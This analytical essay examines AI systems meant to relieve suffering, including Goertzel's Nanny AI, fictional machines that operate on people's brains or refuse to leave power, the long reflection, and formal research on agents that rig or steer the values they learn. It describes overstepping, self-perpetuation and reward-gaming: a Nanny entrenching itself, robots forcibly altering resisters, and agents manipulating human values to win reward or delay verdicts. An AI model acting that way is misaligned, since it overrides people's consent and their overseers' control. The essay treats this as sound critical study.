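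Openness to correction is itself risky. In the forum discussion that Althaus (2011) opened with *LINK*, the commenter jimrandomh pointed out that it is very hard to make a machine accept good corrections without also making it accept bad ones. Jimrandomh thought the clause might work if the Nanny listened only to a few exceptionally good thinkers, provided they stayed sane and kept their values to a great age. These thinkers would then have more influence than any government.

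Other critics doubted that a Nanny would be easier to build than a friendly superintelligence. Vladimir Nesov, in the same discussion, thought it would be harder, because the designers would face the usual difficulties and also have to get a specific wish right. According to GreaterWrong, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon held a similar view, that a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the problems of friendly AI. Goertzel found this implausible. He thought the really difficult problem was keeping a machine's goals intact while it radically rewrites itself, which the Nanny would not do. He seems right that capping its intelligence makes that problem smaller. But the cap doesn't help define "disease" or "involuntary", and a machine ordered to relieve suffering needs those definitions from the start.

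The philosopher David Chalmers had a more practical worry. He argued in *The Singularity* that because a Nanny is harder to build than an ordinary AI of the same intelligence, somebody will probably have built a more intelligent ordinary AI by the time the Nanny is ready. The Nanny would then be obsolete, and people couldn't rely on it for food or medicine. Avoiding this might take an enormous worldwide project, which one breakaway group could wreck. Chalmers still thought the idea deserved serious consideration.

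### A caretaker that stays

Goertzel chose the nanny metaphor because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves. He disliked the idea and compared it to government, which he also considered odious but necessary. Some people feared that the Nanny would become a dictator. Goertzel answered that "power corrupts" describes human psychology, and that a machine built to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with selfish ones. Even if he was right, the Nanny might stay in power by following its orders.

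The handover requires a more intelligent AI, which somebody has to design and test. As jimrandomh noted, that AI would be one of the threatening technologies the Nanny must prevent. Carl Shulman suggested that the ban should probably cover only unauthorised or unsupervised work, in which case the Nanny might well end up supervising the construction of its own replacement. Because it has orders to abolish death, it could judge every candidate too dangerous until the deadline came. It would then have to either entrust billions of lives to a machine it considered unsafe or disobey the order to leave.

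Goertzel conceded that people might relaunch the Nanny for another couple of hundred years if the hard problems remained unsolved after the first 200. Richard Kennaway, another commenter, compared this to the British income tax, which Sir Robert Peel introduced as a temporary measure in 1842. It still expires every year, and Parliament renews it. The 2012 paper includes a version of the Nanny designed to prevent the Singularity "eternally", although one of Goertzel's premises a year earlier was that a permanent or very long restraint on technology is undesirable.

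If births continued at the 2025 rate and nobody died, about three quarters of the people alive at the handover would have been born under the Nanny. They would never have gone hungry or managed an epidemic for themselves. Jimrandomh expected most people to come to trust the machine so much that they would not object to anything it did. They might, however, object to its leaving. The majority test, which is meant to protect people from the Nanny, also applies to the handover. If a strong majority would oppose the result, the test would give the Nanny a reason to stay in power.

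This might not be a failure. These people might understand their situation and like it, and they might not share their ancestors' taste for independence. Judging that two centuries of care had spoiled their judgement would require a standard from outside their own time. A base recorded on the Nanny's first day could supply one, but Goertzel's proposal doesn't include it. When asked what would happen after the 200 years, he said he had no idea, and "that's the whole point." He expected the research done under the Nanny's protection to leave people knowing far more about what is possible than anyone does now.

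### Two stories of complete relief

Yudkowsky's 2004 paper mentions two works of fiction in which machines relieve human suffering first and completely. The stories are useful for checking whether Goertzel's additional clauses would have made any difference, though they are not evidence of what a real AI would do.

In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (Astounding, 1947), small black robots arrive in a town and offer their services free, under the motto "To Serve and Obey, And Guard Men from Harm." They replace the police and the bank tellers, and forbid suicide and anything dangerous. When people resist, the robots operate on their brains to make them happy. Their inventor, Sledge, had made them invulnerable to human exploitation after an earlier discovery of his led to a war that destroyed his planet. This makes them very hard to stop, and when Sledge tries, he fails. The robots operate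 on him, and afterwards he says he is happy.

Under Goertzel's rules, the robots could have permitted suicide, and a majority test would probably have prevented the first operations. The test would have become less effective over time, because every operation removes an opponent. The robots could also have introduced their safety rules one at a time, each too minor to arouse much opposition. Jimrandomh made this objection to the Nanny, arguing that a machine can divide an outrageous act into steps that look innocent. Sledge's precaution resembles Goertzel's inhibition against changing the goals, and both can keep out people who would repair the machine as well as people who would misuse it. Williamson later traced the story's emotional force to his early childhood on a ranch in Mexico, where his mother kept him in a crib for too long and he felt trapped by people he could not hate because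 he loved them.

In Roger Williams's novel *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, written in 1994, computers follow Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human. One computer assures a questioner that machines of its series cannot do anything harmful to people. Another, called Prime Intellect, gains almost unlimited control over matter, makes everyone immortal and grants nearly every wish. It lets people suffer temporary harm if they choose to, but it will not let anyone stay dead. Caroline, one of the oldest people alive, dies elaborately for sport, and the machine restores her each time. After learning that it has destroyed distant alien life as a possible threat to humanity, she finds its builder, Lawrence, who turns out to have no real control over it. Together they force it to undo everything it has done, and they find themselves on an Earth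 with no other people.

Goertzel's order would have let Caroline die, because her death would have been voluntary. It would have done nothing for the aliens, since it covers only human disease and death. The novel's ending also shows how hard complete relief can be to reverse. By the time Caroline wants her old life back, everyone depends on the machine, and stopping it kills all but two people. People who had relied on a Nanny for two centuries might find it almost as dangerous to switch off. In *Prime Intellect and the Singularity*, a later note on the novel, Williams blamed the programmer, Lawrence, but added that he lacked more recent work on goal systems that might have prevented the disaster. Even if such work could have prevented it, the designers would need to get the goals right before the machine takes over.

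### Developers' documents in 2026

The companies that build today's AI models want them to help with such problems, but under human control. In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic hopes they will help defeat diseases and lift billions of people out of poverty. For now, though, it gives not undermining human oversight a higher priority than the model's broader ethical judgement. OpenAI (October 2026), in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation and wants models to serve what people value within limits the company sets. Microsoft's draft code of conduct, which it had not yet used in training, requires a model to accept shutdown and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September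 2026). Under such rules, a model might help a laboratory design a malaria drug, but it would not be an AI authority. People would decide whether to manufacture the drug and who should receive it, and they could stop the model halfway through.

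## The long reflection and the people who live through it

Goertzel wanted a machine to look after the world for up to 200 years while people decided what should follow. The philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord have proposed a wait that could be far longer, with no machine in charge, which they call the long reflection. Humanity would first make itself safe from extinction, then spend centuries or more working out what is valuable, and only then begin irreversible projects such as settling other galaxies.

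Ord described this sequence in a 2020 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*. If humanity could act as one agent, he said, it would put out the fires and install alarms and sprinklers before deciding how to use its resources. He calls the first phase existential security, a state in which the risk of extinction or any other permanent loss of humanity's potential is low and stays low.

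### Ten thousand years of argument

MacAskill's estimates of how long the reflection would last vary widely. *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020) includes a 2018 interview in which MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating these questions for 10,000 years. Later that year, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, he suggested perhaps a million years. He compared civilisation to a person choosing a career, who ought to think about it for at least a few minutes. If humanity lasts a billion years, 10,000 years is the same share of its life as seven hours is of an eighty-year human life, and a million years corresponds to about a month. Ord guessed that the reflection would last centuries or more.

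AI would play a subordinate role in the long reflection. MacAskill thinks it would be reckless to tell obedient machines to work out what is right and then do it, which is roughly what CEV proposes. He would have them supply arguments, and perhaps new kinds of moral experience, while people keep making the moral judgements or hand that task over very gradually. If an AI authority already existed, it could protect the reflection and provide for the people in it, but it would have to let them reach their own conclusions.

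The extrapolation base is therefore live, and over 10,000 years its members would be completely replaced more than a hundred times. The people who finished the inquiry would have grown up in a world shaped by earlier relief. In CEV, the resulting shift in values might contaminate the input, but the long reflection is partly meant to change values, because MacAskill expects present ones to contain terrible mistakes. He points out that Aristotle, though clever and morally serious, defended slavery. A few hundred years ago, people who asked what "we" want from the future would have meant white men, so a base recorded then would have left out most of humanity. But over 10,000 years, habit, comfort or propaganda would also change values in ways that nobody had argued for, and a live base would include those changes too.

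### What happens to the sick and the poor

MacAskill mentioned poverty only in passing in the Future of Life Institute interview. He said that humanity would first become secure and "maybe also along the way" fix the particularly bad problems of the present. He therefore placed relief before the reflection, though the "maybe" suggests that he did not consider it a requirement.

Ord told 80,000 Hours that he makes no claim that people should stop working on short-term ways of helping others. In a passage of his 2020 book, *The Precipice*, that MichaelA quotes, he says that life and progress in most areas "would not be put on hold" during the reflection, and suggests the Renaissance as a model. Scholars then pursued projects that took centuries while everybody else went on farming, trading and building. A review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews quotes Ord as calling existential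 security the task of our time and adding, "The rest can wait." In context, "the rest" means reflecting on the best future and bringing it about. The reviewer replied that some philosophy can't wait either, because it affects which risks are most worth reducing.

MacAskill has since described the long reflection as one possible version of a broader idea, "viatopia". His essay *Viatopia* (2026), written for Forethought, the research group where he works, defines this as a halfway stage from which society is likely to reach something close to the best possible future, even if nobody yet knows what that would be. He borrows John Rawls's notion of primary goods, which rational people want whatever else they want, and looks for equivalents for a whole society. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, technology, the ability to avoid war, gains from trade and a very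 low risk of catastrophe. The list omits health, which Rawls counts among the goods for individuals, but a society with abundance and advanced technology would have little excuse for letting children die of diarrhoea.

He is less sympathetic to arguments for speed. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the view that AI could end death and poverty, so humanity should get there as quickly as possible. Someone aiming for viatopia might answer that avoiding a permanently bad future is more important, even if it delays the benefits. The delay he has in mind is for safety during the development of AI, and he doesn't propose withholding medicine to keep people's values unspoiled.

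MacAskill also rejects what he calls "easy eutopia", the view that removing poverty, ill health and tyranny, and then letting technology develop, would bring humanity most of the way to the best possible future. If that view is correct, relieving suffering is most of what the reflection would recommend, and there is little to wait for. If he is right, the wait has a purpose, but ending those evils would still be an improvement on almost any account of the best future.

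### The 620 billion

At roughly today's rate of 62 million deaths a year, 620 billion people would die during a reflection of 10,000 years. That total is right only if yearly deaths stay constant and medicine never improves. Even then, waiting would be responsible for all of those deaths only if acting at once would have prevented every one.

The first assumption understates how many people would die during the wait. Deaths are currently low relative to the world's population because so many people are young. In a population of constant size, yearly deaths equal the number of people divided by the average length of life, so 62 million deaths among 8.2 billion people would imply an average life of 132 years. If MacAskill's 10 billion debaters lived to 75 on average, 133 million would die each year, or 1.3 trillion over the whole period.

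At most 8.2 billion of those deaths would be of people alive today, and nearly all of them would come in the first century or so. On the person-affecting view, then, a reflection of 10,000 years is hardly worse than one of 120 years. On the impersonal view, all the deaths count, but so do the lives that preceded them and whatever future a better verdict might secure. Bostrom has argued that even a small reduction in the risk of extinction would outweigh the losses from a very long delay. The hardest deaths to excuse are those that people already know how to prevent. At the 2024 rate of 4.9 million a year, 49 billion children would die before the age of five over 10,000 years.

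Neither Ord nor MacAskill has proposed a reflection that freezes progress. Ord expects progress to continue in most fields, and MacAskill assumes far greater technological power than people have now. The figure of 620 billion applies only to a freeze, but it does show how much depends on which fields Ord's "most" leaves out. His examples of steps that could do harm if taken too early include genetically improving human biology, and some medicine comes close to that.

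Success in medicine would create a different problem. If births continued at the 2025 level and nobody died or left the planet, Earth would have about 1.3 trillion people after 10,000 years. Long before then, people would have to limit births or settle space, and settling space is one of the things the reflection is supposed to postpone.

### Living through it

Stocker (2020), in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, questions whether anyone could sustain the project for 10,000 years without harming the people in it or their environment. He also suspects that moral philosophy has to develop from ordinary life and would decline in isolation from it, and he doubts that there is a single best future to discover. His worry about harm is the most relevant to relief, because most of the people who bear the restrictions won't enjoy the eventual result. For example, a man who wants to alter his own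 mind might have to forgo the change for the sake of descendants four hundred generations away.

Replying to a similar complaint, MichaelA argues that the restrictions are narrower than they sound. The reflection requires stopping only actions that might turn out to be major and irreversible mistakes. People could still do things that are relatively minor or that they are already confident are good. Not everyone would have to be a philosopher, since some people would need to keep the economy running. He also suspects that the work would take less than 10,000 years. On this reading, most people would live through the reflection without noticing it, much as people lived through the Renaissance.

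This answers Stocker better for the sick than for the man who wants a new mind. It also assumes that the reflection begins with people's consent. *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are content once they have met their main needs, so the abundance that AI could provide would let humanity settle into reflection without much of a struggle. If so, relief helps make the proposal workable, as it did for Goertzel's Nanny, because people with a dying child have strong reason to defect from a scheme that requires them to wait.

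### A ban that nobody lifts

Robin Hanson, the economist who had objected to CEV, thinks the restrictions would have to be broad. Small local choices tend to move together, and within a few decades they add up to changes that people could reverse only with enormous difficulty. Preventing this for centuries would take much tighter control than preventing nuclear war does, and he thinks the controlling body could fairly be called a world government. People would then get used to a static world and come to think it proper. If ending the ban required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it in place indefinitely.

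Relief is a good example of the kind of change Hanson describes. Vaccinating one child changes very little, but a generation of parents who expect all their children to live may have fewer of them, move to cities and want different things from their governments. No later authority could simply restore the old society. A ban on every cumulative change would rule out vaccination programmes, and one loose enough to allow them would also allow many unplanned changes in the people who are supposed to be reflecting.

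The looser ban seems better, and it is closer to what the advocates have proposed. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, another of MacAskill's essays, suggests several ways to keep options open, including guarding against autocracy, slowing AI progress if it becomes explosive, and delaying the settlement of space and the seizure of resources there. Policing launch sites takes much less work than policing hospitals. To keep a temporary regime from becoming permanent, he recommends laws that expire unless renewed, and cites Thomas Jefferson's view that every law should lapse after 19 years. Intelsat, the international satellite network, began under interim agreements, and negotiations for a permanent settlement opened after five years.

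Expiry dates may not suit a reflection this long. At Jefferson's interval, the ban would need renewing 526 times in 10,000 years. If each renewal had a 1% chance of failing, independently of the others, the ban would have about a 0.5% chance of lasting the full term. And a society that renewed it 526 times might well be the one Hanson fears, renewing from habit, as Parliament does with the income tax. A reflection of a century or two would need only five or ten renewals, which is a reason to prefer Ord's lower figure.

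A related objection concerns the first phase. The EA Forum reference entry *Long reflection* notes that eliminating nearly all existential risk would probably require irreversible decisions about global governance, space and the enhancement of human minds. Those are the decisions that humanity was going to postpone. Ord concedes part of this. In notes that MichaelA quotes, he says the best way to keep options open overall is to lock in a few constraints, and he prefers constraints that a large supermajority could still overturn, as with a constitution.

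An AI authority could enforce the ban without this diplomacy, but it would be a poor fit for the long reflection. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that any single actor with total power probably has the wrong moral views and is less likely to improve them, because good reflection tends to come from dealing with other people, especially equals. He was talking about human rulers. People under an AI authority could still argue with one another, but none of their institutions could overrule it if it misread the result. MacAskill thinks his plan is very unlikely to be followed, because billions of people seldom coordinate so carefully. He cites the eradication of smallpox as a rare comparable case.

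### Whether comfort makes people worse at ethics

Other critics fear that people would reason worse during a reflection with little material progress. In war, trade and engineering, people who reason badly about the world suffer for it. Without those pressures, ideas may spread because they flatter people or help them shame opponents. If the economy stopped growing, one group could gain only at another's expense, and people would use moral arguments to fight for a larger share. Japan closed itself off for more than two centuries and, as far as these critics know, made no great advance in that time.

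This objection is strong against a frozen world but weak against Ord's, where laboratories and markets stay open. The historical evidence is thin in any case, because one closed country cannot show what a wealthy planet would do with ten thousand years. *The Long (Self-)Correction* raises the concern that time to think may not be the main thing people lack, and growth would not remove that concern.

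Relieving suffering could also change people's values directly. Some people devote their lives to others because the state of the world makes them desperate. If an AI authority had already dealt with hunger and disease, fewer of the people reflecting would ever have felt that desperation, and they might settle on gentler or more self-absorbed ideals. Nobody has shown how large this shift would be or whether it would be for the worse. Poverty may distort deliberation too, and it would be odd to keep some people miserable so that others become altruists. A less cruel precaution would be to keep good records of what famine and disease were like.

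### Gloor on options that nobody uses

The case for waiting rests largely on option value, the benefit of leaving a choice to people who will be better placed to make it. Lukas Gloor, whom MichaelA quotes, argues that this benefit is smallest for people whose main concern is suffering. Others tell them they needn't act on their view now, because if it is correct, wise descendants will discover this and act on it. Gloor answers that if wise and kind descendants are in control, they will already have averted most of the bad futures, and that most expected suffering lies in futures where something went wrong early and compassionate people never got control.

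Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 60 per cent chance that careful people end up in charge, with one unit of avoidable suffering remaining, and a 40 per cent chance that things go badly wrong and produce 100 units. The expected total is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 100, or 40.6. Leaving the careful people free to choose lowers that total by at most 0.6, while halving the chance of things going badly wrong lowers it by 19.8.

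Gloor's argument weakens one reason for postponing relief, which is that a wiser age will decide what the sick are owed. That reason depends on the wiser age arriving with the power to act. Gloor grants that option value still counts for something, partly because later generations may learn things that change how they think about suffering. The argument also doesn't show that curing malaria should come before preventing extinction or preventing terrible futures, the two kinds of effort Gloor was comparing.

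### Relief that the proposal permits

MacAskill wants humanity to commit itself, before and during the reflection, only to things that seem extremely good on more or less any moral view. Ord's guiding principle is to minimise lock-in. Together, these principles give a usable test for relief, which is that nearly every moral view should accept it and it should close off few options.

Hardly any moral tradition objects to treating cholera or feeding the starving, and the people who recover can go on to believe whatever they like. Where a minority does object to a treatment, as some believers object to blood transfusions, doctors can offer it without imposing it. Refusing to help leaves people fewer options than helping does, because a child who dies has none left and cannot contribute to the reflection.

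The way help is delivered also affects how easily people can change course later. If an AI authority published the design of a malaria vaccine and a thousand factories made it, people could later change the programme or abandon it. If the authority made every dose itself and let the world's laboratories close, everyone would depend on one supplier, and that would be hard to undo. The first method might be slower. If it were much slower, many more people would die, so the authority could reasonably start with its own doses while it helped the factories to open.

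The two parts of the test can give different results in genetic medicine. A doctor who repairs the blood cells of a child with sickle-cell disease changes nothing that the child will pass on. Editing an embryo could spare its descendants the disease as well, and most people might welcome that, but it begins to change the species whose values are in question. Ord's caution about genetic improvement is plainly aimed at more ambitious changes, and one family's edit locks in very little. Making the same edit in every embryo on Earth would lock in far more, even if each family asked for it. An AI authority following the proposal would probably cure each child without changing what the child passes on, so it would have to treat the same disease in every generation for as long as the reflection lasts.

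## Learning agents whose actions change the values they learn

The caution about editing embryos reflects a wider problem. An AI that treats, feeds and houses people while learning what they value can change those values. Computer scientists have studied this in much simpler machines, and their definitions help distinguish relief that would distort the extrapolation's verdict from relief that would only change the people living under it.

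### Rigging and influence

In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) imagine a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and whose goal is then set by the answer. The child expects to score 10 with the banker's goal but 1 with the doctor's, because banking is easier to do well at. If the child already knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", asking teaches the child nothing, and a child who wants a high score will ask the mother.

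In the general version, an agent acts and observes until it has a complete history h. A learning process then gives a probability P(R | h) to each reward function R, which is a rule for scoring outcomes. The process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control settle which reward function is right, so that the history serves only as evidence about those facts:

P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

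The sum runs over the possible worlds μ. The first factor is the correct reward function in each world, and the second is the probability of that world given everything the agent has seen. The agent's actions can change what it knows about its world, but not which reward function is correct in that world.

A weaker condition is that the agent cannot rig the process. Let e(h) be the average of all the reward functions after history h, weighted by their probabilities, and let g be whatever has happened so far. The process is unriggable if the sum

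Σ P(h | g, π) × e(h)

over all complete histories is the same for every policy π, meaning every plan of action the agent might follow. The agent may still learn a great deal, but no plan lets it expect to push the result in a chosen direction.

If the parents always agree, the child's process is uninfluenceable, since asking either one reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent fair coin toss, the process is unriggable, because the odds are even whichever parent the child asks. The child can still influence it, since the choice of parent determines the answer whenever the two would disagree. If the mother will certainly say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can rig the process by choosing whom to ask.

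An agent that can rig its own learning may do things that are bad by every standard it is considering. Suppose the child loses one point for asking the mother, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 is more than the 1 point available from asking the father. Armstrong and colleagues also trained simple agents on a small grid where they lost 0.1 points per step. In one version both parents would have said "doctor", and the agent learned never to ask. While it remained undecided, it could collect the banker's money and credit itself with half the reward, for a total of 4.9. By the doctor's standard it scored −0.1, whereas an agent that accepted the answer scored 0.9. An AI authority with a similar flaw might keep finding reasons to postpone its verdict.

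### A cure that erases the evidence

An example with invented numbers applies this to interim relief. Suppose that on reflection people would value either A (30 per cent probability) or B (70 per cent). Serving A scores 10 if A is right, serving B scores 4 if B is right, and a mismatch scores 0.

An AI that leaves people alone, learns which value is right and then serves it can expect a score of 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8. If it first persuades everyone to value A, it scores 10 by their new values but only 0.3 × 10 = 3.0 by the values they would otherwise have had, the same as if it had pursued A without asking anybody. A long horizon strengthens the incentive to persuade. If these were yearly scores and persuasion subtracted 100 points at the start, an AI counting only people's current satisfaction would have a higher total after 24 years by persuading them.

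Preventing rigging is not quite enough. Suppose a treatment reshuffled people's values at random, so that the odds afterwards were still 30 to 70 but didn't depend on what people would otherwise have valued. The process would still count as unriggable, because the expected result is the same with or without the treatment. The AI would still score 5.8 by the new values, but it would score about 2.9 by the old ones (0.3 × 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.7 × 4).

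The AI may also have a cure that is worth 1 whichever value is right. If the cure shifts no values, the AI can cure people, learn the right value and serve it, for a total of 6.8. If the cure erases all evidence of what people valued, the AI has to guess. Its best guess is A, worth 3.0, so the total is 4.0, which is less than the 5.8 from waiting. If the AI records people's values before curing them, the total is 6.8 again.

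The loss is the gap of 2.8 between knowing and guessing. If the cure has a chance p of erasing the evidence, the expected loss is 2.8p, and curing at once without a record beats never curing as long as p is below about 36 per cent. But an AI that waits can usually give the cure later. If a late cure is still worth 0.6, waiting scores 6.4, and curing at once without a record is better only when p is below about 14 per cent. Recording first is worthwhile whenever the delay lowers the score by less than 2.8p. For a cholera treatment p is surely tiny, since people who recover still have their memories, books and neighbours. It would be larger for something that altered everybody's mind.

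### Steering and side effects

Turning everyone towards A to get an easier target is deliberate steering, whereas a malaria cure that happens to erase the evidence does so as a side effect. One test is whether the AI would choose the same act if the change in people's values made no difference to its score. It would still cure malaria, but it would have no reason to run the persuasion campaign.

An uninfluenceable learning process removes the AI's motive to steer what it learns, but it doesn't prevent side effects. Before the AI has a record of people's values, it has some reason to avoid changing people, because it might lose information. Once it has the record, that risk is gone, and it scores 6.8 whether the cure leaves people as they were or makes them unrecognisable. It would therefore need a separate reason to care about what its help does to people.

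In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) chose a definition that covers both influence that raises an AI's score and accidental influence. An objective gives an incentive for influence if every best way of pursuing it makes people's values develop differently than they would have if the AI had done nothing. Even an objective that rewards only random behaviour could meet this definition, if that behaviour happened to change people. Other researchers have counted only cases in which a machine could score higher by controlling values, partly because they assumed that accidental influence is more innocent. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, citing simulated recommender systems in which the accidental changes were not harmless.

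There is still reason to fear steering more than side effects. A machine that searches for changes in people's values that increase its reward will find the ones that make people easiest to satisfy, whereas a vaccine's side effects are not selected for this. But a side effect that reaches eight billion people could change values much more than a clumsy attempt at persuasion.

Today's chatbots already change people's values to some extent. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with a persuasive chatbot made people's moral judgements stricter or more lenient, depending on the condition, and the shift persisted for 14 days. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) reports only a temporary shift, towards more personal priorities, after people interacted with language models. Neither result shows how a cure or a steady supply of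 food would affect people's values, but both make it hard to assume that an AI can consult a live base without changing it.

Some formal work still assumes that an assistant can't change the preferences it is learning. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026), an assistant must infer a person's preferences from that person's actions. The preferences may change from round to round, but their whole sequence is fixed before the game begins. This is reasonable for studying how fast an assistant can learn, but it leaves out the danger that an AI relieving suffering now would change the values it is still trying to learn.

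### Judging by values held before the act

Armstrong and colleagues explain their remedy with an envelope. If somebody tells an AI to maximise the reward written in an envelope an hour ago, the AI cannot influence its goal. If the instruction refers to whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, the AI can write its own goal. A third instruction refers to what somebody would have written in an hour's time if nobody had switched the AI on. The AI can still write on the paper, but it learns nothing by doing so about what somebody would otherwise have written.

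A recorded base is like the first envelope and a live base is like the second. The third envelope allows for an hour of further thought without letting the AI contribute to it. A similar substitution can make any learning process uninfluenceable, but the builders then have to settle a great deal in advance. Armstrong and colleagues warn that if people can modify the learning process while it runs, an agent can almost certainly rig it. Yet people would want to correct a process that was going wrong.

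Hibbard's 2014 design turns the first envelope into a scoring rule. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, a model of each person as they are now explores the world that an act would produce, through simulated sight and sound, then rates their life in it from 0 to 1. For N people, the score of the act is:

(1/N) × Σ f(rating by the person now of their life in the future)

The function f rises fastest at the low end, so an improvement of a tenth of a point counts for more in a miserable life than in a comfortable one. Parents answer on behalf of small children.

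Suppose the AI could operate on a man so that he smiled all day. Afterwards he might rate his life at 1, but if his present self rates that future at 0.1, the AI has little reason to operate. The rule also fixes the list of people at the time of the act. Otherwise the AI could raise the average by creating easily pleased people or, unless the dead counted as zeros, by letting discontented people die. In the example with A and B, this rule gives the persuasion campaign 3.0, so the AI would leave people's values alone.

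Hibbard thought it would be a catastrophe if AI systems ran the world "to serve our old values", and compared this to living under the prejudices of past centuries. His AI therefore has to relearn people's values periodically, perhaps at every step, whether or not this raises its score by the values it already has. This is a compromise between a recorded and a live base. The AI never gains by steering people, because it judges each act by values they held beforehand. But relieving suffering changes people a little between readings, and each new reading includes the change. After a thousand readings, the recorded values might be largely a product of the AI's help.

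### Eight criteria for people who change

Carroll and colleagues asked whether any general rule could determine which of a person's changing values an AI should serve. Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard description of an agent that acts step by step in a changing world. The world has a state s, and the person has a state of mind θ, which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. Each action changes the probabilities of the next s and the next θ. Every θ has its own reward function, so a person can score the same event differently in different states of mind.

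In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially scores each step without the theories at 10 and each step with them at −100. Once converted, he scores each step with them at 100 and each step without them at −100. If each step is scored by the values Bob holds at the time, converting him earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 over three steps, while leaving him alone earns 30. No policy is best by both his original and his converted values, which Carroll and colleagues call normative ambiguity.

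A second example, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, concerns a man named Derek whose greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate it if he became one.

The table compares eight possible objectives for the AI. R(θ, t) is the score that a person in state of mind θ gives to what happens at step t. The person's state of mind is θ₀ at the start, θₜ at step t and θₙ at the end.

| Criterion | What the AI maximises | Where it fails |
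|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Σ R(θₜ, t) | It converts Bob if there are three or more steps |
| Final reward | Σ R(θₙ, t) | It converts Bob even if there is only one step, since only the converted Bob's opinion counts |
| Initial reward | Σ R(θ₀, t) | It can hold people to their first values, and it makes Derek a poet and keeps him one |
| Natural shifts | Σ R(θ, t), using the states of mind people would have had without the AI | It gives up on helping people improve on that course, and still makes Derek a poet |
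| Constrained real-time | Σ R(θₜ, t), provided that states of mind develop as they would without the AI | It often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | R(θₜ, t) for the present step alone | It serves clickbait, whose costs come later |
| Privileged reward | Σ R(θ*, t) for one state of mind θ* judged to be correct | Somebody has to choose θ*, and serving it can still change people for the worse |
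| ParetoUD | A policy that every reachable θ likes at least as much as inaction, and that no other such policy improves on for one θ without loss to another | It often permits only inaction |

Carroll and colleagues classify CEV under privileged reward because it uses the standpoint of an idealised self to judge everything. This classification describes the goal well, but it gives an AI no way to find out what the idealised self thinks while relieving suffering is changing the actual self.

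The initial-reward criterion is closest to a recorded base, and one of their examples shows how it could interfere with ordinary life. In a cooking game, a player at first likes only delivering finished soups, but comes to enjoy any task by doing it. A robot that serves the player's first preference has a reason to keep the player from putting an onion in a pot, in case they start to like it. An AI authority working from a record might similarly discourage people from trying anything that could change their minds. Retraining it from time to time might not help, because people who have been kept from changing may ask to stay as they are.

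ParetoUD looks more promising for relief, since nearly everyone would prefer treatment for cholera to nothing. But it rejects an action if a person in any state of mind the AI could bring about would object, even if the AI never brings that state about. An AI able to rewrite minds could make someone want cholera, so the test would reject the treatment. The test therefore becomes stricter as the AI becomes more powerful. Excluding states of mind that only manipulation could produce would solve this, but someone would then have to define manipulation.

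No one can make that judgement from the numbers alone. Carroll and colleagues describe a tired woman, Diana, who doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising but is glad of the nudges once she feels energetic. Her scores are identical to Bob's. Many people would let the trainer nudge Diana but forbid the AI to convert Bob, yet a formula based only on the scores has to treat the two cases alike. An AI can also shift beliefs in the opposite direction to Bob's. Costello and colleagues found in 2024 that brief conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months.

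Carroll and colleagues conclude that designers must either tolerate a lot of inaction or decide which kinds of influence are acceptable. They don't consider the problem hopeless, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of changing selves. People can do this partly because the person being helped can refuse or complain, and an AI authority would have to preserve some equivalent of those options.

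### What a record misses

Recording values before acting restores the full 6.8 only if the record is accurate. If the record identifies the right value nine times in ten, whichever value that is, following it scores 0.9 × 5.8 + 1 = 6.22 with the cure, which is still better than waiting without the cure. Errors do more damage when they all favor the same value. A record that always indicates B would give the AI a total of 0.7 × 4 + 1 = 3.8, slightly worse than keeping no record and betting on A.

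Such errors are likely if the AI has to question people. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, review evidence that people partly form their preferences as they answer. People are more willing to choose a medical treatment when a doctor describes the odds of surviving it than when the doctor describes the equivalent odds of dying. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers replaced the plain question "Which path do you prefer?" with wordings meant to favour one model of preference or another. Answers moved towards the favoured model, although at least one of the shifts was not statistically significant. An AI that could read brains might avoid this problem, but it would still have to choose when to read them. Hunger makes people more impatient, and scarcity draws their attention to urgent needs. A record made on the first day of relief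 would include those effects, along with any hopes that people had lowered because of poverty and come to regard as their own.

Kanwal and Tran also divide preferences into layers, from passing wants through practical goals and identity to abstract values. A record of a sick man's requests may reveal little about what he wants his life to be, but a verdict meant to last depends most on those deeper layers.

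A record of people's values also affects those people once an AI acts on it. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) simulates a population in which everyone has an AI assistant with its own model of that person's values. At each step the assistant updates its model, while the person's values move partly towards whatever suits their changing circumstances and partly towards the assistant's model. If the model updates slowly, the person's values adapt more slowly to their circumstances.

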